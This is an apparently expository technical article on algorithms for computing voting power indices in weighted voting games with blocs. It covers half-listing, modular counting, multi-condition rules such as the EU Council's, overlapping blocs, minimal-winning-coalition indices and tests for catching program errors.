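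The remainders for several primes together determine the full number. By the Chinese remainder theorem, only one number from 0 up to the product of the primes minus 1 leaves a given set of remainders. For example, A1 has at most 32 swings in the plain vote. If the remainder is 0 for the prime 11 and 11 for the prime 13, A1 has 11 swings, because no other number below 143, the product of the two primes, leaves those remainders. The final count must be smaller than the product, but intermediate numbers can be larger.

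With Jin and Wu's rule, the primes must also be larger than q. The rule divides by every x up to q − 1, and division by x is impossible among the remainders if x is a multiple of the prime. With the prime 3, the rule for the fourth entry reads

0 · T(3) = 0

because both 3 and 15 leave no remainder. Every possible value of T(3) satisfies this. A prime above q can never divide any of the numbers from 1 to q − 1, so the problem does not occur.

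Kakimura and Terai print the condition for the primes as q < α ≤ n, but q is usually larger than n, in which case no prime qualifies. The upper limit is unnecessary, and larger primes are better because fewer are needed, as long as each fits in a machine word.

Ordinary tables need no division, so they can use any primes. The halving method doesn't divide by the weights either, but an exact fast Fourier transform requires a suitable prime. A common choice is 998,244,353 = 119 · 2^23 + 1, which works for products with up to about 8.4 million coefficients.

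In the second test committee, a voter in the largest bloc has at most 2^136 swings, so three 62-bit primes are enough for the Banzhaf–Owen index. For the Owen index, the final number can be as large as m! · p_k!, which has 655 bits and requires eleven primes. If we replace m! with lcm(1, …, m) and p_k! with lcm(1, …, p_k), as for the smaller outer multipliers, this falls to 192 bits and four primes.

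Each prime requires a separate run. For ordinary tables, three runs with single-word numbers take about as long as one run with three-word numbers, so the long integers that Staudacher and colleagues use work just as well. Remainders are most useful with fast multiplication or when memory is short.

A single prime is often enough for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a count is zero. *A Near-Linear Pseudopolynomial Time Algorithm for Subset Sum* (2016) uses a random prime to shorten the numbers from about n bits to the length of the prime. Jin and Wu explain that this rarely goes wrong because a nonzero count of at most 2^n has at most n different prime factors, so a prime chosen at random from a large range is very unlikely to divide it.

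Counting each voter's swings modulo a random prime is a quick way to look for voters without power. If the remainder is not 0, the voter certainly has power. If it is 0, the voter almost certainly has none, and repeating the count with a second random prime makes an error even less likely.

### Weights too large for any table

None of these methods helps if the weights have 15 digits, since even short tables would be far too long. For such cases, Klinz and Woeginger (2005), in *Faster algorithms for computing power indices in weighted voting games*, use an approach that depends only on the number of voters. Meglicki (2010), in *Generating functions partitioning algorithm for computing power indices in weighted voting games*, describes how it works:

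1. Divide the voters into two halves.
2. List the weights of all the coalitions within each half.
3. Sort both lists.
4. Count the pairs, one coalition from each list, that together form a swing.

We can count the suitable pairs without trying every one, because the range of suitable partners in the second list moves down as we go up the first. Two markers can follow the ends of this range in a single sweep, and the difference between their positions is the number of partners for the current entry in the first list. The idea comes from a 1974 algorithm by Horowitz and Sahni for the knapsack problem.

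With n voters, each list has about 2^(n/2) entries instead of 2^n. Klinz and Woeginger's algorithm takes about n² · 2^(n/2) steps to compute all the voters' Banzhaf indices. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) raised the question of whether a faster algorithm exists, and Meglicki reduced the time to about n · 2^(n/2). His algorithm merges coalitions of equal weight and removes a voter from a finished list instead of building a new one. With whole-number weights, each list needs at most q entries, so the time is also at most of the order of nq.

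For a voter in bloc k, the simplest way to divide the other players is to put the m − 1 other blocs in one group and the p_k − 1 fellow members in the other. For A1, this gives the lists 0, 3, 4, 7 and 0, 1, 2, 3, and the calculation is the same as with running sums. This division also works well for the Owen index, because each entry in the first list can be stored with its outer weight and each entry in the second with its inner weight.

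However, one list can be much longer than the other. With 10 blocs and 40 members in the largest, the lists have 2^9 and 2^39 entries. For the Banzhaf–Owen index, we can move 15 of the fellow members to the shorter list, giving each list 2^24 entries, or about 17 million. In general, an even division gives about 2^((m+p_k−2)/2) entries per list. For the Owen index, a mixed list requires separate running sums for the different numbers of blocs and members, which can take up to m · p_k times as long.

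Suppose a committee has 40 blocs of up to 12 members each. For a member of a 12-member bloc, checking all 2^50 coalitions would take days, as it would for a voter in the Electoral College. With half-listing, the program can instead process two lists of 34 million entries each in seconds, whether the weights have 5 digits or 15.

Meglicki points out that the weights do not have to be whole numbers. The program can therefore use square roots directly, but it must calculate them precisely enough to determine whether each coalition meets the quota.

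Memory can become the limit before running time does. *Solve worst-case Subset Sum faster than O\*(2^{n/2})*, an entry in a collection of open problems last checked in August 2026, credits Schroeppel and Shamir with reducing the memory from about 2^(n/2) to 2^(n/4), for the same running time, when deciding whether any subset reaches a target. The technique should also work for counting swings, because the sweep reads each list in order and never needs the whole list at once. According to the same entry, nobody had found a worst-case algorithm whose running time has an exponent smaller than n/2.

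### Using several processors

Once the quotient table is finished, the program can process all the blocs in parallel. Staudacher and colleagues consider their algorithms particularly well suited to this because the votes inside different blocs do not depend on each other. In 2021 they knew of no publication on computing power indices in parallel.

With short tables, each processor needs the shared quotient table and the weights of its own bloc's members. The work inside bloc k is roughly proportional to p_k · W_k for the Banzhaf–Owen index and p_k² · W_k for the other two, so the program should start with the blocs that have the largest values. Otherwise, one large bloc can keep a single processor busy long after the others have finished. If one bloc accounts for most of the work, it helps to divide its members among the processors after building its inner table.

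Runs with different primes are also independent. In half-listing, each processor can take a section of the first list and compare it with the whole second list.

### Choosing a method

An ordinary table has up to q entries, and a list of half the players has about 2^((m+p−2)/2). The list is shorter if m + p − 2 is less than about 6.6 times the number of digits in q. For a six-digit quota, the limit is about 40 blocs and members combined. If the quota is above half the votes, the smaller number W − q + 1 replaces q here as well.

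| Size of the committee | Method | Order of the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| m + p up to about 30 | Check every case | n · 2^(m+p−2) |
| m + p − 2 below 6.6 times the digits in q, and up to about 60 | Half-listing | n · 2^((m+p)/2) for Banzhaf–Owen |
| More blocs or members, q up to about 9 digits | Short tables with running sums | qm + pW for Banzhaf–Owen, qm² + p²W for Owen |
| Many hundreds of blocs or members in one bloc, and short tables too slow | Halving with fast multiplication modulo primes | W log W log n for Banzhaf–Owen, (m + p)W log W for Owen |

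The limits are approximate and depend on the computer. A table for a nine-digit quota can need 8 GB even with one word per entry, and so can a list of 2^30 weights. For running time, Uno assumed in 2003 that a personal computer performs about 10^11 basic steps per hour. This is still a reasonable estimate for programs that use long integers, since the program of Staudacher and colleagues performed about 1.8 · 10^11 steps per hour when computing the Banzhaf–Owen indices of the second test committee.

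None of these methods can handle 200 blocs with 15-digit weights, because the table would have quadrillions of entries and each half-list would have about 2^99. An exact result would be possible only if we could find much smaller weights that leave the winning coalitions unchanged.

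## Several majorities, overlapping blocs and indices of minimal winning coalitions

The procedures so far assume that one weight decides the vote, that each voter belongs to exactly one bloc, and that every swing counts. Some committees don't satisfy the first or second assumption, and some indices don't satisfy the third. The tables usually still work with modifications, but the calculation needs larger tables or more of them.

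### Several conditions at once

Some voting rules require more than one majority. *A General Model for Multi-Parameter Weighted Voting Games* points out that a country's influence may depend on its population, its economy and its contributions, and that it is hard to justify combining these into one weight. Under an "and" rule, a coalition wins only if it reaches a separate quota for each weight.

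Alonso-Meijide, Bilbao and colleagues provide generating functions for such votes with blocs in *Weighted multiple majority games with unions* (2009). Each weight gets its own variable. Suppose the members of the example committee represent different numbers of people.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| People (millions) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

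A proposal now needs 9 of the 13 votes and the support of members representing at least 7 of the 10 million people. A voter with w votes and v million people has the factor 1 + x^w·u^v, and a bloc's factor uses the totals of its members. For A1, the product is

(1 + x^4·u^3)(1 + x^3·u)(1 + x^2·u^3)(1 + x·u)

The swings are no longer the coalitions with q − w_i to q − 1 votes. For example, blocs B and C together with A1 have 10 votes, which meets the quota q, but they represent only 6 million people, which is too few. They win when A2 joins, so this coalition is a swing for A2.

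In a table, each entry now has two coordinates, x for votes and y for people. We start from the coalition of all voters and let members leave, as before, but keep only entries that win. This loses nothing, because a coalition that falls short of either quota can't recover when more members leave. Let K be the finished table for a bloc. For a member i with w_i votes and v_i million people, the last step becomes:

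```
for each winning entry (x, y), from the highest down:
    U(x, y) = K(x, y) - U(x+w_i, y+v_i)
    if (x-w_i, y-v_i) is a losing entry:
        swings(i) = swings(i) + U(x, y)
```

For bloc A, this gives the following results.

| | Swings, votes only | Swings, both conditions | Banzhaf–Owen, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 4 | 1/4 |
| A2 | 5 | 6 | 3/8 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 |

The quotient game is unchanged, since A still wins with either B or C, and B and C still lose without A, so the second condition only shifts power inside bloc A. The other two indices need the same extra dimensions for sizes as before. The Owen indices of A's members, for instance, are now 7/36, 13/36 and 1/9, which again add up to 2/3.

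This makes the table longer. Instead of five entries, it has 5 · 4 = 20, and in general the lengths for the different weights multiply. With three weights of 1,000 possible values each, a full table would have a billion entries. Most of them may be zero, however, so storing only the non-zero entries becomes more attractive with each additional weight.

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues also use several variables, but for an "or" rule, in which some voters refuse to cooperate. In the game [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], suppose voter 1 refuses to work with voter 2, and voter 3 with voter 4. A proposal passes if some group of supporters who are all willing to work together has at least 5 votes. No single set of weights can describe this rule. Replacing voter 3 with voter 1 turns the losing coalition {3, 4, 5} into a winning one, so voter 1 would need a larger weight than voter 3. But the same replacement turns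 the winning coalition {2, 3, 5} into a losing one, because voters 1 and 2 do not cooperate, so voter 3 would also need a larger weight than voter 1.

The method uses one variable for the votes in each of the four largest compatible groups. A coalition loses if it has fewer than 5 votes in each group, so for an "or" rule it is easier to count the losing coalitions from below. A full table of all weights in this example would have 7 · 6 · 6 · 5 = 1,260 entries, but there are only 32 coalitions, so listing them is simpler.

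### The Council of the European Union

The best-known voting rule with several conditions is used by the Council of the European Union, where each member state's government has a representative. Petróczy and Csató (2026) recall Penrose's 1946 warning that votes in proportion to population would give the representatives of large nations too much power. The Council's rules have since been designed to balance population against the equality of states.

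Under the Treaty of Nice, a European Commission proposal in a Council of 27 states needed 255 of 345 weighted votes, the support of at least 14 states and, if a member asked for a check, 62% of the population. The dimension of a voting rule is the smallest number of weighted votes that can express it when all of them must pass. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting Games* gives the dimension as 2 for passing laws in the United States and 3 for European Union rules with a condition on the number of countries. Carreras, Freixas and Magaña (2016), in *Dimension, egalitarianism and decisiveness of European voting systems*, found that the number of conditions in the Council's rules can't in general be reduced. A program therefore can't generally reduce the number of weighted votes it tracks by using different weights.

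The present rule, from the Treaty of Lisbon, has no weighted votes. A proposal from the Commission needs the support of at least 55% of the states (15 of 27), which together must have at least 65% of the population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so a proposal with 24 supporters passes whatever their population.

The 2009 paper by Alonso-Meijide, Bilbao and colleagues calculated and compared the bloc indices under the Nice rules and the new rules then proposed. The newer rule requires much less computation. If we express populations in thousandths of the total and count down from the full Council, the three Nice conditions require 91 · 14 · 381 entries, or about 485,000, while the two main conditions of the present rule require 13 · 351, or about 4,600.

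The blocking clause adds an "or", but the procedure above can handle it unchanged, because an entry's number of states and their total population are enough to determine whether it wins. The table also keeps entries with 24 or more states and less than 65% of the population.

Only 3,304 of the 134 million possible coalitions have 24 or more members, so the clause can hardly affect an index that treats all coalitions as equally likely. It can matter much more for the Owen index. Suppose France, Germany and Italy, which have nearly half the population, form a bloc, and the other 24 states vote alone. Without the clause, the bloc has a veto. With it, the other 24 can pass a proposal if they are unanimous. This removes one of the bloc's 2^24 possible swings, so its Banzhaf index in the quotient game falls by about one in 17 million. But the bloc arrives last in one of every 25 orders and no longer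 decides the outcome in those orders, so its Owen total falls by 0.04.

For a Council of this size, it is safer to list the coalitions using exact populations instead of thousandths. Even without blocs, the other 26 states can form only 2^26, or about 67 million, coalitions for each state. The tables become necessary for larger bodies.

### Voters who belong to several blocs

Blocs can overlap. For example, France belongs to both the European Union and NATO, while the United States belongs to NATO but not the European Union. Rodríguez-Veiga and colleagues compute two indices for overlapping blocs, one that generalizes the Banzhaf–Owen index and the configuration index, which generalizes the Owen index.

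We go through the blocs that voter i belongs to one at a time. As before, fellow members can join one by one and other blocs only as wholes, except that the voter's remaining blocs are left out until we reach them. We then sum over all of the voter's blocs to get the index. For the generalized Banzhaf–Owen index, we again divide the number of swings through bloc k by 2^(m+p_k−2).

Their example is the game [3; 1, 2, 2, 1] with three blocs. D contains voters 1, 2 and 3, E contains voters 2 and 3, and F contains voters 3 and 4.

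| Voter | Through D | Through E | Through F | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/16 | – | – | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2/16 | 1/8 | – | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.375 |
| 4 | – | – | 1/8 | 0.125 |

These values are harder to interpret than the ordinary Banzhaf–Owen index. The divisor counts all the other blocs, including those that contain the voter and therefore can't join. A voter who decided every vote alone would have an index of 1 if they belonged to one or two blocs, 3/4 if they belonged to three and 1/2 if they belonged to four. So the index is not the probability of deciding the outcome, and it can understate the power of voters who belong to many blocs.

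The configuration index does not have this problem. In the example, its values are 1/9, 5/18, 4/9 and 1/6, which add up to 1. Its weights correspond to blocs arriving in random order, with each voter acting through the first of its blocs to arrive.

In the polynomial for voter 1, voter 2 can enter the same coalition twice, as a fellow member of D and again as part of E. To correct for this, Rodríguez-Veiga and colleagues give every voter j a tag t_j:

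(1 + x^2·t_2)(1 + x^2·t_3)(1 + x^4·t_2·t_3)(1 + x^3·t_3·t_4)

If voter 2 joins alone and E joins too, the term is x^6·t_2^2·t_3. The exponent of t_2 shows that voter 2 has entered twice, so we subtract the 2 extra votes and get x^4. After correcting all the terms and removing the tags, we have

1 + 2x^2 + 2x^3 + 5x^4 + 6x^5

With a quota of 3, voter 1 has a swing only at x^2, where the coefficient is 2, and the correction makes no difference. It does make a difference with a quota of 6, which requires all four voters to agree. Voter 1 then has six swings, the coefficient of x^5, but without the correction the count would be two.

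The tags also undo much of the saving from using polynomials because they keep terms of equal weight from merging, as a separate variable for each voter would. The product above has 14 different terms before the correction but only five different weights after it. In a large committee, the number of terms can double with each additional bloc or fellow member.

A program can avoid most of this by tracking only the voters who could enter twice and recording whether each is already in the coalition. With v such voters, this takes at most 2^v copies of an ordinary table, however many other voters there are.

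If many voters are shared but only a few blocs overlap, it is better to list the combinations of overlapping blocs. For each combination, we know which members of voter i's bloc are already in the coalition. Such a member has the factor 2 instead of 1 + x^w, since joining again or not makes no difference to the coalition. For voter 1, the combination with F alone gives

2x^3(1 + x^2) = 2x^3 + 2x^5

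where the 2 stands for voter 3, who is already in F. The remaining members go into a table as usual. The work then doubles only with each additional overlapping bloc. Neither shortcut helps when both the overlapping blocs and the shared voters number in the hundreds.

Rodríguez-Veiga and colleagues apply their method to the European Parliament of 2015, treating each of the 28 countries as one voter with as many votes as it has seats. They group the countries once by geography and culture and once by income. One group of eight eastern countries appears in both groupings, so there are six distinct blocs. For each country, there are at most 32 combinations of the other blocs to list.

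| | Seats | Generalized Banzhaf–Owen | Configuration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 96 | 0.208 | 0.139 |
| United Kingdom | 73 | 0.130 | 0.088 |
| Italy | 73 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Belgium | 21 | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Greece | 21 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Finland | 13 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Luxembourg | 6 | 0.015 | 0.013 |

Countries with equal numbers of seats can have quite different power, and the two indices disagree on whether Italy or the United Kingdom has more. I would not read much into the individual values, since members of the Parliament mostly vote with their party group rather than their country. But the values show how strongly the choice of groups affects the result.

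### Coalitions without spare members

Manfred Holler proposed the Public Good index in 1982, arguing that in many situations the only coalitions that will form are minimal winning coalitions, in which every member is needed to win. A voter's index is the number of minimal winning coalitions that contain it, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

The example committee without blocs has seven minimal winning coalitions, all with exactly 9 votes. One consists of the three voters with 3 votes each. Each of the other six consists of two of those voters, A2 and one of the voters with a single vote.

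| Weight of the voter | Minimal winning coalitions | Public Good index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5/27 |
| 2 | 6 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/9 |

A2, with 2 votes, has more power than the voters with 3, which cannot happen with the Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index. A2 belongs to more winning coalitions in which every member is needed. This result follows from the index's definition, so anyone who considers it unreasonable would need a different index.

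The ordinary removal rule cannot count minimal winning coalitions, because it does not determine whether the other members are also needed. Staudacher and colleagues solve this by sorting the voters by weight, heaviest first. A winning coalition is minimal exactly when it loses without its lightest member, so only that member needs checking.

To count the minimal winning coalitions that contain voter i, we split each one just before i. The heavier part comes from the ordinary table T of the voters listed before i. For the rest, let B(i, y) be the number of sets that begin with voter i, have at least y votes, and would have fewer than y without their last member. If the heavier part has x votes, the rest must supply q − x, so

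number for i = Σ_x T(x) · B(i, q − x)

B(i, y) is 1 for y from 1 to w_i, because voter i alone is enough and any further member would be unnecessary. For larger y,

B(i, y) = B(i+1, y − w_i) + B(i+1, y − w_i + w_(i+1))

The first term counts the sets that contain the next voter. The second counts those that do not, by pretending that the next voter has joined and raising the target by that voter's weight. This lets the program fill in each row from the one below:

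| Set begins with | y = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| B1 (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C1 (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 (2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For A2, the three heavier voters can form three coalitions with 6 votes. Each needs 3 more votes, and B gives two ways to supply them, so the count is 3 · 2 = 6. Coalitions with 0 or 3 votes contribute nothing, because A2 and the lighter voters can't supply the remaining 9 or 6. B(i, q) alone is the answer only for the first voter in the list, not for every voter, as an aside by Staudacher and colleagues suggests. For B1 it would give 2 instead of 5.

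The method takes about qn steps for all voters together and stores about q numbers, since the program can update T and B one voter at a time. With a quota of 100,000, it took 72 seconds for 2,000 voters.

### Six ways to allow for blocs

*Computing the Public Good Index for Weighted Voting Games with Precoalitions* (Staudacher, 2023) gives algorithms for all six versions of the Public Good index for voting with blocs. The versions differ mainly in their assumption about what would happen if a member left its bloc. In the table, V is the weight of the heaviest bloc.

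| Version | If a member leaves | Power inside the bloc | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | Not considered | The bloc's index, divided equally | qm |
| Union | Not considered | Each member is credited with all of the bloc's minimal winning coalitions | qm |
| Threat 1 | All blocs dissolve | In proportion to the members' indices without blocs | q(m + n) |
| Threat 2 | Only its own bloc dissolves | In proportion to their indices in a vote against the other blocs | qm(m + p) |
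| Threat 3 | The rest of its bloc stays together | In proportion to each member's index after leaving alone | qmn |
| Owen Extended | Part of the bloc can join the other blocs | By how often a member belongs to a part that is just large enough | qm(m + p) + mpV² |

In the example, the quotient game has two minimal winning coalitions, A with B and A with C. Therefore, the blocs' own indices are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

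| | Solidarity | Union | Threat 1 | Threat 2 | Threat 3 | Owen Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/6 | 2/9 | 5/28 | 3/14 | 5/28 | 5/24 |
| A2 | 1/6 | 2/9 | 3/14 | 3/14 | 5/28 | 5/24 |
| A3 | 1/6 | 2/9 | 3/28 | 1/14 | 1/7 | 1/12 |
| B1 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 5/32 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B2 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 3/32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

B2's power depends heavily on the version chosen. B2 cannot change any outcome while the other blocs stay together, so the last three versions give it no power. Threat 1 gives it some power because its departure would supposedly break up bloc A as well. Solidarity and Union give it as much power as B1, on the view that every member of a successful bloc benefits equally.

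Union is the only version in which a bloc's total can differ from its index in the quotient game. B and C are interchangeable in that game, but B's members have 2/9 in total and C1 has 1/9, because B has two members.

The first five versions need only the method for the plain index, run once or several times with different lists of players. Threat 2 requires one run for each bloc, and Threat 3 requires one for each voter. For the third test committee, which has 3,434 voters in 200 blocs, Threat 2 takes about 1.8 billion steps and Threat 3 takes about 25 billion.

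The Owen Extended version is harder. It requires calculating, for each minimal winning coalition of blocs, the members' Public Good indices in the vote inside bloc k. When A joins with B, the members of A must supply 5 votes, and A1 and A2 are the only group that can do so with no member to spare. When A joins with C, they must supply all 6, so all three are needed. Multiplying the average of 1/2 and 1/3 by the bloc's index of 1/2 gives A1 an index of 5/24.

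Here we can't add up the votes inside a bloc before turning to its members, as we could for the ordinary Owen index, because each vote has its own total to divide by, 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. Staudacher instead calculates the members' indices for every quota from 1 to the bloc's weight, then counts how often each quota occurs. To find the minimal winning coalitions of blocs, the program sorts the blocs by weight and goes through those that could be the lightest in a coalition. The printed instructions stop this loop one bloc too early, so in the example they would miss the coalition of A and C. The running-time estimate correctly includes the last bloc.

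Preparing the indices for every quota can take most of the time. One of Staudacher's test committees has 1,031 voters and 22,031 votes in 60 blocs, the largest with 52 members and the heaviest with 1,493 votes. The term mpV² is about 7 billion, while qm(m + p) is about 74 million at a simple majority. This explains why the quota hardly affected the running time in the tests.

Fast polynomial multiplication should help here, because the formula for the number of minimal winning coalitions multiplies two lists, T and B, and neither depends on the quota. One multiplication gives a member's numbers for all quotas at once, which reduces the work from mpV² to about mpV log V. For the same committee, that is about 50 million units of work instead of 7 billion, though each unit takes several operations.

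### Only the smallest coalitions

Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues' Felsenthal Owen index uses only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. They assume that each of the smallest winning coalitions of blocs is equally likely to form and that its blocs divide the power equally. Within each bloc, one of the smallest sufficient groups of members then divides the bloc's share in the same way. In the example, the results equal those of the Owen Extended version because the two minimal winning coalitions of blocs are the same size and each bloc has only one minimal group in each coalition.

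They applied the index to the International Monetary Fund as of March 2025, with a quota of 50% and the 188 members then represented on its Executive Board. When all countries vote separately, a majority needs at least nine of them, and 77 countries have some power. On the board, seven constituencies can form a majority, and only 38 countries have any power. Guatemala ranks 83rd by votes but is among the ten most powerful countries on the board. France and the United Kingdom have less power on the board than when countries vote separately.

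This index is easier to compute than the Owen Extended version. A winning coalition of the smallest possible size is always minimal, so we need only the ordinary tables with sizes, not B. We find the smallest size, s, by adding the heaviest blocs first, and the quotient table then needs only s rows. Inside a bloc, running sums over one table of weights and sizes give the number of sufficient groups for every quota. The calculation takes about qms + p²W steps, no more than the Owen index with short tables.

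### The Deegan–Packel and Johnston indices

The Deegan–Packel index treats all minimal winning coalitions as equally likely and divides the power in each one equally among its members. The Johnston index also includes winning coalitions with spare members, but divides the power only among the members needed to win. Without blocs, the table methods take about qn² steps for the Deegan–Packel index and qn³ for the Johnston index. Staudacher and colleagues report the following times for a committee with 150 voters and a quota of 35,951.

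| Index | Time |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.14 s |
| Public Good | 0.38 s |
| Deegan–Packel | 51 s |
| Johnston | 5,943 s |

Both indices have versions for blocs, but in 2023 Staudacher noted that nobody had developed table methods for them, and none seems to have appeared since. Such a method looks feasible for Deegan–Packel. If the bloc version chooses among minimal coalitions at both levels, as the Felsenthal Owen index does among the smallest ones, Staudacher's procedure for the Owen Extended index can be adapted by recording the number of blocs in each coalition and calculating the members' Deegan–Packel indices for every quota in place of their Public Good indices. The inner part would then take about p times as long, or mp²V² steps without fast multiplication.

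The Johnston index is more difficult because it depends on how many members of a coalition are needed, and this number changes when spare members join. In a plain vote, the needed members are always the heaviest in the coalition, so Staudacher and colleagues look for the lightest needed member and count the ways to add lighter voters without making that member unnecessary. A bloc, however, can be needed as a whole even if none of its members is. For example, if a bloc has three members with one vote each and must supply one vote, any one of them can leave without changing the outcome. A method for blocs would therefore have to count needed blocs and needed members separately. It would also extend a procedure that is already slow, taking 43 minutes to compute the plain Johnston index for 60 voters with a quota of 100,000.

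## Checking the results and finding errors

A program with an error usually still runs to the end and prints plausible fractions. The tests below are ordered from least to most effort. The first three work for committees of any size, the next two also need a program for the plain indices, and the last needs a committee small enough that every case can be listed.

| | Test | Expected result | Errors it reveals |
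|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the members of a bloc | Equal votes give equal indices, and more votes never give a lower one | Tables damaged between one voter and the next |
| 2 | Add up all voters | 1 for the Owen index | Wrong range of weights, wrong factorials, overflow |
| 3 | Add up each bloc | The bloc's index in the quotient game: Shapley–Shubik for Owen, Banzhaf for symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | The same errors, and which bloc they are in |
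| 4 | Make every voter a bloc of one | Shapley–Shubik for Owen, Banzhaf for the other two | Errors in the vote between blocs |
| 5 | Put all voters in one bloc | Banzhaf for Banzhaf–Owen, Shapley–Shubik for the other two | Errors in the vote inside a bloc |
| 6 | List every case | The same fractions | Most of what the other tests miss, including a wrong quota |

The Banzhaf–Owen index has no fixed total for the committee or for a bloc, so the tests of totals do not apply to it. The only exception is a bloc of one or two members, whose total must equal the bloc's Banzhaf index in the quotient game. For larger blocs, we can run a program for the plain Banzhaf index on the game between the bloc's members and the other blocs, and check that it gives the same results.

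*POWIC* (2011), from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, and the Python package *powerindices*, on PyPI, are independent programs that compute the plain indices. They are also useful for the tests with one-member blocs and with a single bloc.

The bloc's index in the quotient game should also come from a separate calculation. Suppose the quotient game is [9; 6, 4, 3] and a program forgets to leave coalitions containing bloc B out of its table. Under the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, the indices of B's members then add up to 1/2. If the program calculates B's own index from the same faulty table, it also gets 1/2, and the test passes. A separate calculation gives the correct value, 1/4. For the Owen index, the total for all voters also reveals the error, because it is 4/3 instead of 1.

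Listing every coalition for a few hundred random committees of up to ten voters takes only seconds. The listing program should add up each coalition's votes with and without voter i and compare both totals with the quota. If it instead checks whether the other members' total weight is between q − w_i and q − 1, it can repeat a mistake in the main program. Exact fractions are best for comparing the results, since rounded decimals can hide small differences.

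### A second test game

Staudacher and colleagues give results for the game [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 3], in which voters 2, 3 and 4 form a bloc and the other two are alone.

| | Banzhaf–Owen | Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 5 (3 votes each) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Voters 2, 3 and 4 (1 vote each) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| *Middle bloc together* | *3/4* | *1/2* | *1/3* |
| *All five voters* | *7/4* | *3/2* | *1* |

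This game shows why comparing the indices of equal members is useful. If a program overwrites the bloc's table when it removes voter 2 and then reuses that table for voters 3 and 4, it computes Banzhaf–Owen indices of 1/4, 1/8 and 0 for voters 2, 3 and 4.

However, the game's symmetry hides some errors. Each of the three blocs has 3 votes, and the members of the middle bloc are interchangeable, so the Owen indices are the same for every quota from 1 to 9. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf indices are the same for quotas of 4, 5 and 6. Only the Banzhaf–Owen index reveals that a quota of 5 has been changed to 4 or 6 by mistake, because the values for the middle bloc's members drop from 1/4 to 1/8.

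Every swing of a middle member also includes exactly one other bloc and one fellow member, so a program with wrong factorials for other numbers of blocs or members would still get these voters right. The example committee is a good complement because its swings are more varied. Its results also depend on the quota. If the quota rises from 9 to 10, C1 loses all its power under each of the three indices.

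Staudacher and colleagues provide a plain game, [6; 4, 3, 1, 1, 1], that suits the two tests with extreme coalition structures. Its Banzhaf indices are 11/16 for the first voter, 5/16 for the second and 3/16 for each of the others. Its Shapley–Shubik indices are 9/20, 1/5 and 7/60. A program for the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index should return the Banzhaf indices when all five voters are alone and the Shapley–Shubik indices when they form one bloc. If it does the opposite, it has swapped the outer and inner weights.

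### Loops in the wrong direction

When counting from below, a program must enter voters with x running downwards and remove them with x running upwards. When counting from above, it must reverse both directions. In the second test game, the middle bloc starts with two coalitions of weight 6 and one of weight 9. Entering its three members in the right and wrong directions gives the following tables.

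| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Swings per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entering the members | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Upwards (correct) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Downwards (wrong) | 21 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 13 |

With the wrong direction, a member can leave the same coalition several times, and the Banzhaf–Owen index becomes 13/16 instead of 4/16. The resulting table contains 43 winning coalitions, although the three members and two other blocs can form only 32 coalitions, so comparing the sum of the entries with the number of possible coalitions is another quick check.

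The same mistake is less obvious when the program removes a voter, because the wrong result looks reasonable. If the program copies the finished table and then goes through it upwards, it subtracts the old entry at weight 6 from the entry at weight 5. This gives 6 − 3 = 3 swings instead of 4, and an index of 3/16.

Neither test game reveals this type of error in the quotient table. In both games, the full committee has only 4 votes more than the quota and every bloc has at least 3 votes, so no bloc can be removed twice without the coalition losing. Making every voter a bloc of one reveals the error, because a voter with one vote can be removed several times and the coalition still wins.

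### A quota or range off by one

Lemma 5 of Kakimura and Terai contains a misprint that starts the sum for the Shapley–Shubik index at q − w_i − 1 instead of q − w_i. Testing the formula on three voters with one vote each reveals the error, but only for some quotas.

Under the unanimity rule [3; 1, 1, 1], a voter is pivotal only when both others have already joined, so the only coalition to count has weight 2. Its factor is 2!0!/3! = 1/3, which is the correct index. The printed limit also includes the two coalitions of weight 1, each with a factor of 1!1!/3! = 1/6, so every voter's index doubles to 2/3 and the indices sum to 2 instead of 1.

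With majority rule, [2; 1, 1, 1], the printed formula gives the correct 1/3. The extra weight is now 0. Only the empty coalition has that weight, and the formula omits it because it starts with coalitions of one member. Kakimura and Terai can start there because they assume no voter can win alone. A program that drops this assumption and starts with the empty coalition would get 2/3 under majority rule too.

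In the second test game, an Owen program with the same mistake gives the correct 1/3 for voters 1 and 5, but 2/9 instead of 1/9 for each of the other three. The error is detectable because the values add up to 4/3 instead of 1.

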